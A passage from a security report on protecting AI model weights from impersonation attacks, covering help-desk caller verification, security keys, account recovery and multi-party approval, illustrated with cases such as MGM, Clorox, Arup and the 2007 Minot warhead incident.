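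CISA also publishes few of these reports, and it may choose the exercises with the most to teach, which could favour dramatic failures. The team took over four of the five networks without help. Even if CISA had chosen the organisations at random and published every result, the true share of networks that the team could take over this way might be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Because the organisations volunteered and CISA published selectively, the five cases cannot support even that estimate.

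Compulsory tests would avoid the bias that comes from testing only volunteers. CISA has legal authority to look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems without their permission or advance notice, and the GAO did not need the consent of the suppliers and guards it tested. A government body with similar authority over AI companies could also test those that would not volunteer because they expected to do badly.

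## Checking that a caller is who they claim to be

Testers found that help desks at some British financial firms barely checked who was contacting them. Adding a check helps only if it requires evidence that the real employee can supply and an impostor who has prepared for the call cannot. An employee number isn't enough, because the impostor may have found it.

The need to verify callers is growing. The security firm Mandiant found that deceptive phone calls overtook email phishing as a way into organisations in 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *'Vishing' Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat*.

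### What an impostor would need

The table ranks common kinds of evidence, roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|
| Personal facts, such as an employee number | A search of public profiles or leaked data |
| Caller ID | A service that displays a false number |
| A recognised voice or face | Recordings of the person and software to imitate them |
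| An answered call back to a number on file | Control of the employee's phone number, or of the company's record of it |
| A shared passphrase | The phrase, from someone who knows it or a place that stores it |
| A cryptographic key | The device that holds the key, and usually its PIN |
| Appearance in person with identity documents | False documents, a resemblance to the employee, and a willingness to risk arrest |

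Personal facts do not prove who a caller is, even when the agent checks them carefully. HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department, describes callers who gave the last four digits of an employee's Social Security number and the employee's company ID number. The help desks accepted these answers and registered a new login device for the caller. Asking for more such facts would add little security, since one leaked file may contain them all.

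A familiar voice is also weak evidence of identity, because AI can now imitate voices convincingly. US federal guidelines for digital identity forbid automated systems from identifying people by voice.

Calling the employee back on the number in the company's records defeats a false caller ID. This fails if the impostor has taken over the employee's number, which phone companies' agents often allowed in Lee and colleagues' experiment. It also fails if the impostor first persuades someone to change the number on file, so a company should not rely on a recently changed number.

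A passphrase protects against a stolen phone number, but agents need access to the phrase to check it. If two hundred agents can look it up, an attacker can trick any of them into revealing it. Whether a passphrase or a phone number is the safer check therefore depends on how the company stores each.

Requiring callers to appear in person is slow, but it raises the attacker's risk. Someone abroad can phone many help desks in a day without much fear of arrest, whereas a visitor has to travel, appear on camera and risk being detained. Staff still need something reliable to compare the visitor with, such as a photograph the company took when it hired the employee. Otherwise, a visitor with a good story may do as well as the students who collected office keys at Twente.

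### How a key resists deception

A security key is a small device that holds a secret cryptographic key. When an employee logs in, the website sends a fresh challenge and the device signs it. In the most common system, the signature works only for the web address where the employee registered the key. If an impostor lures the employee to a fake site, the device either has no key for that address or produces a signature that the real site will reject.

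A code from a text message or an app lacks this protection because the employee types it in, so a fake site can pass it to the real one before it expires. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore do not count any such code as phishing-resistant, since their definition requires protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

The best measurements come from a Google study, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), which examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google's software asked for more proof of identity, and the researchers recorded whether the attacker could supply it. Most attempts came from automated programs. The data also included 50,867 challenges to attackers who had stolen passwords by phishing, and 453 to attackers who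 had targeted particular people.

| Proof requested | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Genuine users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of last login | 10% | Too few to measure | 62% |
| Phone number on the account | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Answer to a security question | 93% | Too few to measure | 37% |
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% | 45% |
| Approval on the user's phone | 99% | 90% | 35% |
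| Security key | 100% | Both of two attempts | Not part of this test |

Security questions did well against phishing because many victims had forgotten their answers and so couldn't reveal them. Genuine owners trying to recover an account answered successfully only 22% of the time, so a help desk that relied on such questions would turn away most of its real callers.

Text messages and phone approvals performed similarly against ordinary phishing, but targeted attackers defeated text messages more than twice as often as phone approvals. This may be because the approval screen shows where the login is coming from, so the owner might notice that someone else is logging in.

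Judging by the margin of error, the perfect score for security keys comes from only about a dozen phishing attempts, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five. The key's design is stronger evidence than the score, because it removes the step at which a person could hand over the login.

These security figures come from observation, so they are weaker evidence than a trial would give. Google's software chose the strongest challenge available for each account, and people who buy security keys probably take more care in other ways. Doerfler and colleagues also counted an attempt as stopped if the attacker skipped the challenge, although the attacker could sometimes try a different one. Across all challenges, Google kept phishers out of 92% of the accounts they attacked.

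The last column does come from a trial, in which Google showed randomly selected challenges to users on familiar devices. Users could skip the challenge after five seconds and still reach their account, so the pass rates are probably lower than in ordinary use.

The more recent support for keys comes from experts' recommendations. In *Scattered Spider* (2023), the FBI and CISA tell organisations to require phishing-resistant login wherever they can. The advisory, which they updated in July 2025 with agencies from Canada, Australia and Britain, concerns a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks.

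A key doesn't protect everything that happens after login. *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA* (Paganini, 2026) reported in September that attackers posing as IT staff were still stealing employees' active Microsoft 365 sessions, which let them in without a new login. Employees therefore also need a way to verify the help desk, such as hanging up and calling the number in the company directory.

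### Why account recovery undoes a strong login

A security key is only as secure as the process for replacing it. If a help-desk agent will register a new key for any caller who knows an employee number, an attacker with that number can get a working key by phone, without having to defeat the login.

The FBI and CISA report that members of Scattered Spider pose as employees and persuade help desks to reset passwords and transfer login devices. They often call several times, first to learn what the help desk requires, so a company can't rely on keeping its verification questions secret. Their advisory recommends phishing-resistant login and staff training, but it sets out no specific check for callers.

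HC3 suggests calling the employee back on the number on record and contacting the employee's supervisor. It also notes that some hospitals require the employee to come to the help desk in person. These are expert recommendations, and HC3 gives no figures for how much they reduce successful attacks.

NIST treats recovery as a separate process with its own rules. For accounts with two-factor login, it accepts any of these:

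- two recovery codes obtained in different ways, such as one printed at registration and one sent to a known address
- one recovery code together with a login method that still works
- a repeat of the original identity check

NIST's strictest rule covers accounts that have the highest level of login security and whose holders had their identity checked on site, under supervision, when the organisation opened the account. To recover such an account, the person must match a biometric record, such as a facial image or fingerprint, taken during that check. NIST also requires organisations to notify the account holder after every recovery, so that the real owner can object.

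The NIST standard allows an employee with even the strongest kind of key to recover their account with two codes if the organisation originally used a weaker identity check. This is a risk for cluster access because an impostor could persuade the employee to read both codes aloud. An AI company that wants recovery to be as strong as login should therefore record each employee's photograph or other biometric in person before granting access to the weights.

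A strict recovery process would be easier to sustain if fewer people needed it. NIST advises organisations to encourage at least two login methods for each person. Suppose 500 employees each have a 10% chance of losing a key in a given year. With one key each, about 50 would need recovery. With a spare each, only about five would lose both, if the losses were independent. That requires keeping the spare in a different place, so that one stolen bag doesn't contain both keys.

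### MGM Resorts and Clorox

In September 2023, the casino company MGM Resorts suffered one of the best-known help-desk attacks. NextgenID (2026), a vendor of identity checks, puts the cost at more than $100 million and says Scattered Spider phoned the help desk and got the login factor reset. If that account is right, the failed check relied on what the caller could say. Carlton Fields' *HHS Warns Health Care Sector of AI-Driven Phishing, Social Engineering Attacks* also lists the casino company Caesars Entertainment among the victims of help-desk attacks.

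A similar attack hit Clorox, a US maker of household goods, a month earlier. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, in a California court. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents gave an intruder new passwords without checking who was calling. Business Today (2025) reports that Clorox claims $380 million in damage, including more than $49 million for repairing its systems.

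According to The Record, Clorox says in its complaint that its rules from January 2023 required agents to direct callers to an online tool for verification and password resets. If the tool was unavailable, agents were supposed to ask for the manager's name and the caller's account username. Clorox alleges that an agent instead asked no further questions and reset the employee's passwords for their main login and for remote access to the network.

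Cognizant disputes the blame. It said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed".

Even if Clorox's account is accurate and the agent skipped the check, following the rules might not have stopped the intruder, because a prepared caller could pass the fallback check. A caller can often find a manager's name on a networking site, and may be able to work out a username from the pattern of an email address. The online tool may have been much stronger, but unless the agent could independently confirm that it was down, an attacker could avoid it by saying it wasn't working.

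### A fake meeting and a good question

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting. The employee had at first been suspicious of an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer, but found the meeting reassuring. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with the head office in Britain.

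The employee recognized a face and voice, but that check failed. The Hong Kong government later explained that the fraudsters had recorded the whole meeting in advance, probably using online video of the executive, so there was no real conversation. Asking a question that needed an answer might have exposed them, but would be less reliable against current AI systems, some of which can hold a conversation. Calling the head office before the first transfer would have worked against either kind of imitation, provided that the employee looked up the number independently.

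Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a caller had imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, in a call to another executive at the carmaker. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the answer was recent and private, unlike an employee number, which is stored in many databases.

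Such stories do not show how often a personal question exposes an impostor. Journalists are much less likely to hear about an impostor who guessed correctly, or who talked the employee out of asking, than about one who failed to answer. If questions exposed only 100 of 1,000 impostors, rather than 900, there would still be plenty of successes to write about. Measuring the success rate would require a test that counted every attempt.

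Verifying a caller's identity by asking a question also requires the employee to become suspicious, think of a suitable question and challenge a person who may really be the boss. With a standing rule to call back before every large payment, the employee doesn't have to do any of this.

### Counting losses before and after

A fraudster may call someone and persuade them to send money to an account by giving a false name for its owner. Since 2020, British banks have guarded against this with an automatic check called Confirmation of Payee. The payer's bank compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warns the payer if they differ. The account name comes from the receiving bank, so the fraudster can't supply it during the call.

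The Payment Systems Regulator ordered Britain's six largest banking groups to introduce the checks in 2019. Losses to scams of this general kind then rose, reaching £355 million in the first half of 2021, up 71% according to Vixio, and more than £580 million for the whole year. The regulator reported that they had fallen to about £213 million in the first half of 2024.

This before-and-after comparison can make the checks look useless or highly effective, depending on the year it ends. Fraud was changing for other reasons, and criminals could use banks that had not yet joined the system. The regulator considers the checks effective, but the national totals don't isolate their effect.

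If help desk software only warns an agent that an identity check is incomplete, the agent can ignore the warning. The security specialist Steven Murdoch told IBS Intelligence that customers might develop "warning fatigue" if they saw too many alerts, and help desk agents face the same problem. Software that refuses to continue until the check is complete would avoid it.

The results are clearer for Britain's requirement, introduced in October 2024, that payment firms reimburse many victims of these scams. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation the regulator commissioned, found that losses through the main system for fast transfers fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The evaluation did not cover Confirmation of Payee, so the figure does not directly measure the effect of name checks.

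The Payment Systems Regulator says the incentives appear to be working because the firms with the most fraud improved most. That argument is weakened by the fact that firms with unusually high losses in one period tend to improve in the next even without a new policy. Still, the result makes it plausible that organisations check more carefully when they have to pay for mistakes. An AI company could make an outside help desk contractually liable for its mistakes, although compensation would not recover stolen weights.

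None of this evidence measures how well call-backs work. The FBI (2025) advises people to distrust caller ID, hang up, find the correct number and call it themselves, and HC3 gives similar advice to help desks. These expert recommendations are well reasoned, but a company that adopts a call-back rule can't look up how many deceptions it should expect the rule to prevent.

### Delays, lockouts and impatient executives

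Every strict check sometimes locks out the right person. Google (2019) reported that 38% of users in one experiment did not have their phone with them when asked to prove their identity. Even so, more than 97% of the users Doerfler and colleagues studied got into their accounts within a short time. A company whose engineers carry their keys to work should have fewer lockouts than Google had with the general public.

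The delay is tolerable if the strictest process covers only a few accounts. If 50 engineers can use the main training cluster and each needs a full recovery once every five years, the company would handle ten recoveries a year. Even if each took a whole working day, the company would lose only ten days of work. Applying the same process to every forgotten password in a company of several thousand people would cause much more disruption, and staff would soon look for ways around it.

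Emergencies are the strongest case for an exception to the identity check. An engineer may lose a key while a training run is failing and every hour wastes expensive computing time. The company can prepare by keeping another engineer on call who already has access and can make the repair. The locked-out engineer can advise by phone without logging in. If only one person can fix the cluster, the company needs a second trained engineer more than a faster reset.

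An executive who is locked out before an important meeting may demand an immediate reset, and an agent who works for a contractor may fear a complaint to the client. An impostor can make the same demand, and the agent may be unable to tell the two calls apart. HC3 warns that an impostor may also claim to be too busy to take a call back.

A written policy that protects agents who refuse would help, especially if executives had publicly agreed to it. Software that keeps the reset function locked until each check is recorded protects them better, because an agent can truthfully tell an insistent executive that they have no way to unlock it. A duty manager could find a security officer sooner, but should not be able to waive the check.

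### Resetting one engineer's login key

Suppose an engineer who can read model weights phones the help desk to say her security key is missing. When she joined, the company photographed her in person and gave her two keys. Its software prevents a help-desk agent acting alone from resetting an account with cluster access. The following procedure combines HC3's recommendations with NIST's stricter approach to recovery.

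| Stage | What the company checks | Who checks, and how | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | Whether she still has her spare key | Agent, by phone | The agent suspends the missing key and starts recovery |
| Call back | Whether she made the request | Agent, on a long-standing number in the personnel records | No reset. If she denies the request, the agent reports an attack |
| Manager | Whether she still needs cluster access | Agent, through the company directory | The request waits for the manager or a named deputy |
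| Visit | Whether her face matches her identity document and the company's photograph | Security officer, at a company office | The officer issues no key and alerts the security team |
| New key | Whether the new key works and the old one does not | Officer and engineer, on a company computer | The account stays suspended |

If she has the spare, she logs in with it and registers a replacement herself. NIST doesn't count this as account recovery, because she has already proved her identity with a strong method. The agent doesn't need to judge her voice or her answers.

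If she doesn't have the spare, the agent suspends the missing key before verifying her identity. An impostor could use this to lock her out for a day, but not to get in. It makes sense to require less evidence for removing access than for granting it, particularly when a thief may already have the key.

The agent then ends the call and rings her back. The agent asks only whether she made the request, never for a password or code, so that nobody can later imitate the call to collect one. The agent should also avoid confirming the request through the company's chat system. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider often searches victims' internal messages and joins calls about the response to its own attack.

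The call back is meant to catch an ordinary impostor early and warn the security team. It is too weak to justify a new key, since someone may have taken over her number. The main evidence comes from the visit, where the officer compares her face with the document and the stored photograph. The officer then watches her register the new key, cancels the old one and signs the account out everywhere. A second approver would add protection against an officer who is deceived or dishonest.

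After an employee's account is recovered, the system notifies her and her manager through contact details that weren't changed during the recovery. Either can freeze the account immediately. For the first day, the company might allow the account to be used for running jobs on the cluster but not for copying weights, which would give her time to notice a recovery she didn't request.

If she loses the key at a conference abroad, she can visit another company office or wait until she returns. Meanwhile, the company can give her a temporary account for email and ordinary documents, with no route to the cluster. A video call would be quicker, but it would rely on the kind of evidence that failed at Arup. Engineers who live far from any office need a different arrangement before they get access, such as a third key in a bank deposit box.

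If she answers the callback and says she never phoned, the agent leaves her account suspended until the security team has checked recent logins. The agent also alerts every other agent, including those at any contractor, because the impostor may already be calling one of them.

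## Requiring a second person to approve access

Even a strict identity check sometimes fails, and an attacker who gets past it can do whatever the impersonated employee's account allows. A company can limit the damage by requiring at least one other person to approve sensitive actions, such as accessing the weights. This rule, called multi-party authorization, is enforced by software or hardware. An attacker then has to deceive or impersonate a second person as well, or find a way around the rule.

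Anthropic recommended this control for AI companies in a 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*. Under its proposal, nobody has standing access to the most critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time.

### What counts as multi-party authorization

Under multi-party authorization, the storage system rejects an administrator's command to open the weight files until someone else approves it from another account. A company might instead require two signatures on a form, but if the administrator's account can open the files without them, an impostor who controls the account will ignore the form.

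Reviewing access afterwards is also different from requiring approval beforehand. A colleague who reads the logs every week may discover misuse, and the prospect of discovery may deter an employee. But if a thief copied the weights before the review, the company cannot recall them.

A company can encrypt the weights and split the key among five people so that any three of them can rebuild it. The rule is built into the mathematics, so an administrator can't switch it off by changing a setting. However, the key holders may not know why someone wants the key, and a rebuilt key keeps working until the company encrypts the files again with a new key. The machines that run a model also have to decrypt it. Key splitting therefore suits backup copies better than files that engineers work with every day.

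Multi-party authorization is available in ordinary office software. IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) reports that Google added it to Workspace, its package of business tools, in April 2024 for sensitive administrator actions such as turning off two-factor login. Only customers with more than one top-level administrator can use it.

*Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a broader control on Google's own systems, meant to stop any employee acting alone from reaching user data "directly or indirectly" without authorization and a reason. Model weights can also be reached indirectly. An engineer who can't open the files may be able to change the program that loads them so that it sends a copy elsewhere. Google's control checks that new code and settings meet minimum standards before they run. An AI company would similarly need a second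 person to approve changes to any software that handles the weights.

### One request for access to weights

Suppose an engineer has to find out why a saved copy of a model will not load. The procedure below draws on *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers on limiting what each account can do. The procedure adds an assigned approver and a phone call to guard against deception.

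1. The engineer requests permission to read one set of files for two hours and enters the number of the repair ticket. The software confirms that the ticket exists, is still open and belongs to her.
2. The software assigns an approver who understands the work but does not report to her.
3. The approver opens the ticket himself and reads the original error report. He then calls the engineer on the number in the company directory to confirm that she made the request.
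4. If he approves, the software lets her run a few diagnostic commands on those files. It does not let her copy them.
5. The system records the request, the ticket, the approval and each command.
6. After two hours, the permission expires automatically. If she needs longer, she makes a new request.

Narrow permissions make the approver's job easier. Barrett and colleagues point out that someone who approves a specific action knows much better what they are authorizing than someone who approves membership in a powerful group. They also warn that when an engineer opens an unrestricted session on a machine, the log may show little beyond the fact that the session took place.

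The commands in step 4 can run through a proxy, an intermediate machine that passes approved requests to the protected system. Google sets up its protected systems to accept requests only from the proxy, so it can require a second approval and keep a log in one place.

*Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a simpler version of the workflow, in a tool that grants temporary permissions. The approver receives an email, follows a link and sees the requested resource, the role and the reason. The tool keeps no database of requests, partly so that an attacker cannot gain extra permissions by breaking into one. But a phishing email can look the same as a real request, so approvers would be safer opening the approval page themselves and logging in with a security key.

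A company also needs a way to bypass the approval system if it fails, which is the kind of "break glass" access that worried RAND's experts. Barrett and colleagues advise limiting this access to the team responsible for keeping the system running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. For some systems, they would allow it only from particular rooms with extra physical security. In many emergencies, a second person can approve unusually broad access for a short time, so no bypass is needed.

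### The chance that both people fail

Suppose an attacker's request needs two approvals. The first person wrongly approves it with probability *a*, and the second with probability *b*. If their mistakes have correlation *c*, the chance that both approve is

*ab* + *c*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If the two people decide independently, the chance that both fail is *ab*. The rest of the formula adds the double failures that occur because what deceives one person also tends to deceive the other. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when *c* is 0 and 5.5% when *c* is 0.5. The second approver therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by 90% in the first case and 45% in the second.

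Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem when estimating how often one human error follows another. Their standard handbook, published in 1983, defines five levels of dependence between two tasks. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the handbook's equations, which match the formula above when both failure rates are equal.

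| Level of dependence | Equivalent *c* | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% |
| Low | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% |

Yang and Park note that the handbook's levels had no documented basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. In a preliminary attempt to replace them with data, Yang and Park studied students operating a simulated nuclear plant. They estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions at 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials, and the same student performed both actions in a pair. The results are weak evidence about two people who approve access, so an AI company can't look up a realistic value of *c*.

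Many approval systems count the person who makes the request as one of the two parties. If an attacker has already taken over that person's account, *a* is 1 and the formula reduces to *b*. The other approver is then the only human check, and if that approver fails 10% of the time, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding. The approver in the example phones the engineer because a request from her account doesn't prove that she sent it.

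Requiring a second approval also protects less if the requester can keep asking until someone agrees. If there are ten independent approvers and each wrongly agrees 10% of the time, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the first approval also has a 10% chance of going wrong, the attacker succeeds about 6.5% of the time instead of 1%. In practice the ten would not be fully independent, which would lower the figure. If they all reacted to the attacker's story in the same way, asking ten would give the attacker no better chance than asking one.

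### Making the second approval count

Assigning the approver prevents this kind of shopping around. It also prevents an attacker from preparing a story for the most trusting person on the team. If the choice were purely random, the approver might not understand the request, so the software should choose from a pool of people who know the work.

When an approver refuses a request, the software should alert the security team and block the same request from going to anyone else. Otherwise, an attacker can cancel the request and resubmit it until the software assigns someone who approves it. Blocking will also hold up some genuine requests, because approvers will sometimes refuse them by mistake. If a company handles 1,000 genuine requests a year and approvers wrongly refuse 2% of them, engineers will have to appeal to a security officer 20 times a year. That is manageable if the officer sees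 each refusal and the reason for it.

To keep *c* low, the approver needs to see the original evidence. Confirming a request with the person who made it shows only that the request is genuine, just as confirming the licence that US regulators issued to a fake company would show only that the licence was genuine. If an attacker has persuaded an engineer that a partner organisation urgently needs a copy of the weights, she will truthfully tell the approver that she made the request. He can discover the deception only by examining the message that deceived her or by contacting the partner organisation himself.

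Approvers also have to feel able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the system is "of little value" if approvers can't really say no, and warn that an engineer may be uncomfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". Suppose an approver wrongly agrees to 10% of false requests that seem to come from equals but 40% of those that seem to come from executives. An attacker will pose as an executive, so the 40% rate is the one that matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals.

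Two approvers can also fail together because they use similar equipment. Staff in a large organisation often have identical, centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. The attacker could then make the request on one machine and approve it on another without deceiving a second person. Google addresses this by requiring the requester to confirm very risky actions on a separate, specially secured phone. Barrett and colleagues note that this confirmation does not stop a dishonest requester, so they recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

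### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers who have measured how well this works distinguish independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by announcing the dose and asking for confirmation.

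Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Australia. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, compared what the observers saw with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an incomplete check or none for 6.5%, and an independent check for 1.0%.

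Where policy required a double check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. This result mainly concerns primed checks, since the 36 independent ones were too few to judge. Where policy did not require a double check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more attentively when they have their own reason to check. Another possible explanation is that more careful nurses asked for more checks, since the checks were not assigned at random.

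In medicine, the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found little firm evidence that double-checking reduces errors. It identified 13 studies and rated three as good. One, from a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with double-checking. The reviewers read another as showing no significant link, and the third measured only whether nurses performed the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

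The good-quality study that found no significant link was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient. The researchers planted two errors and randomly assigned each pair a drug that required either one check or two.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

These differences are large but very uncertain because there were so few pairs. If two nurses each independently missed the wrong dose 91% of the time, both would miss it 83% of the time, but the double-check group missed it only 67% of the time. The choice of drug may explain this lower rate, because the double-check group gave insulin while the other group gave a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Within the double-check group, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones.

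A much larger trial covered 129,234 doses in three Australian wards. Errors occurred in 2.98 of every 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. Koyama and colleagues point out that errors fell in all the wards during the trial, perhaps because staff knew researchers were studying them. The researchers also learned of some kinds of error only if a nurse reported them.

In its reply to the review, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that high-quality studies are scarce but defended the judicious use of independent double checks. The two positions are compatible because most of the evidence doesn't separate independent checks from primed ones.

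An approval page that displays the engineer's explanation above a large "approve" button primes the approver to agree. To make the check more independent, the software could first show the approver only the repair ticket, ask which files the engineer needs and for how long, and then compare the answer with the request. This would take longer, and nobody appears to have tested it against a deceptive request.

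The medical evidence is also limited because a nurse's mistake is accidental, whereas an attacker designs a false request to look right to whoever checks it. A second person may therefore be better at catching a mistake than at catching a well-prepared pretext. But an approver can phone the requester and take an hour to decide, which a nurse on a busy ward usually cannot do.

### The missiles at Minot

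On 30 August 2007, a US Air Force bomber carried nuclear warheads by mistake from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. It was supposed to carry two pylons, each holding six cruise missiles without warheads. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot had changed which pylons to send but not updated the documents that crews used each day. One of the pylons on the old list still had its warheads.

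Four groups should have noticed the nuclear warheads before the bomber took off. The crew that opened the storage facility did not properly check the missiles, and the crew that towed them, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew skipped their required checks. According to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, the navigator inspected only the pylon on the right wing, which was correctly disarmed. The crew that unloaded the bomber at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

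The checks at Minot failed for shared reasons, so treating them as independent would have badly understated the risk of missing an armed missile. Four independent checks that each missed one 10% of the time would all miss it only once in 10,000 attempts. At Minot, however, the crews apparently believed that the missiles carried no warheads, and the base had gradually allowed shortcuts. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but the towing crew began hitching up the trailer before the check was finished.

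Each crew once had to verify the missiles' serial numbers and sign a formal document when it took custody of them. The Air Force had also dropped this requirement for bomber weapons, though it kept it for the warheads of long-range missiles. Some of the crews that the Board later interviewed did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it. Inspectors did not notice the drift from procedure, partly because they tested only a small part of the crews' work.

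Software could have prevented the skipped steps by refusing to release the missiles until each crew recorded its check, but a crew could still have recorded a check without looking inside. Similarly, an approver who believes another team has already examined a request may approve it without reading it. A company should therefore specify what an approver must examine, and have someone occasionally compare the approvals with what the approvers opened.

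### When more checkers mean less checking

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people can make a system less secure. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) responded to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises the three mechanisms that Sagan described:

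- Common-mode failure: one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.
- Shirking: people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too.
- Overcompensation: people take more risks because they feel protected.

Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made the mistake easier to miss, although one crash is not enough evidence that fewer people would have found it.

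Shirking can outweigh the benefit of a second approver. Suppose one person working alone wrongly approves 10% of false requests, but two people who rely on each other each wrongly approve 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both wrongly approve 4% of false requests, which is still better than one person working alone. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both wrongly approve 12%, so one approver would be safer.

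The strength of the effect is uncertain. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that no public data showed how strong Sagan's mechanisms were. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 points less effective. If the guards' chances combine independently, two guards together are 84% effective, three are 83% effective, and six are 0% effective. Bunn showed that a small change in the assumptions reverses this result. If each additional guard instead makes the others only 5% less effective in relative terms, their combined effectiveness rises quickly to almost 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

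Even with Sagan's pessimistic numbers, adding a second guard helps, but adding a third does not. For access to weights, this suggests requiring one attentive approver besides the requester before considering a chain of five. Bunn also observed that a larger guard force allows two people to be present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Similarly, any company that adopts multi-party authorization needs enough qualified staff to have a second person available at night and during holidays.

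*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards, and its results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows how the mechanisms could work rather than how often they occur. Bunn proposed getting better evidence from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already have to undergo. Observers could compare how guard forces of different sizes perform, although guards who know a test is in progress are less likely to shirk.

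Norman added that the most dedicated employees will prop open a locked door if it keeps getting in the way of their work. An engineer who waits three hours for every approval may make a private copy of the files, and an attacker could then steal that copy without anyone's approval.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests automatically after seeing many harmless ones. If an approver handles 1,000 requests a year and one of them is false, they can approve everything without reading it, be right 99.9% of the time, and probably never learn of the mistake. Code review carries the same risk, since most changes engineers send to colleagues are also harmless.

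Attackers exploit a similar habit when they repeatedly send login prompts to someone's phone, hoping the person will eventually accept one. In Doerfler and colleagues' study, about one in ten targeted attempts got past phone approvals, but the figures do not show how many of those users had grown tired of prompts and how many believed a false story.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that nurses used primed checks to get the required second signature. The researchers considered the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole check for an unchanged dose, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is usually sound for medicines, but for access requests it would help an attacker who copied the details of a request the approver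 had already accepted.

Staff may skip most of a check even during an exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of drug administration, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Forty-eight percent checked the dose, the most commonly completed item, and fewer than 30% completed any of the others.

Workload explains part of this. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks when they were interrupted, were short of time, had no second nurse available or thought the task was low-risk. It recommends requiring checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff and time to do them. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double check took 6.4 minutes on average. If an access approval took as long, an approver with 20 requests a day would spend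 more than two hours on them.

An AI company can remove the need for most access requests. If engineers often ask to read weight files so they can run the same diagnostic test, the company can build a tool that runs the test without showing them the files. Barrett and colleagues recommend using records of temporary access to find such cases. They also have teams at Google review recent emergency access together, partly because colleagues can recognise when someone keeps opening a resource that their work doesn't require.

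The company could also insert harmless false requests among the real ones. Approvers would then more often see requests they should refuse, and the company could immediately tell those who caught a false one that they were right. Approving a test request should not open any files, so that a mistake has no consequences. Too many tests would waste time and might teach approvers to recognise tests rather than attacks.

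### Measuring the effect at an AI company

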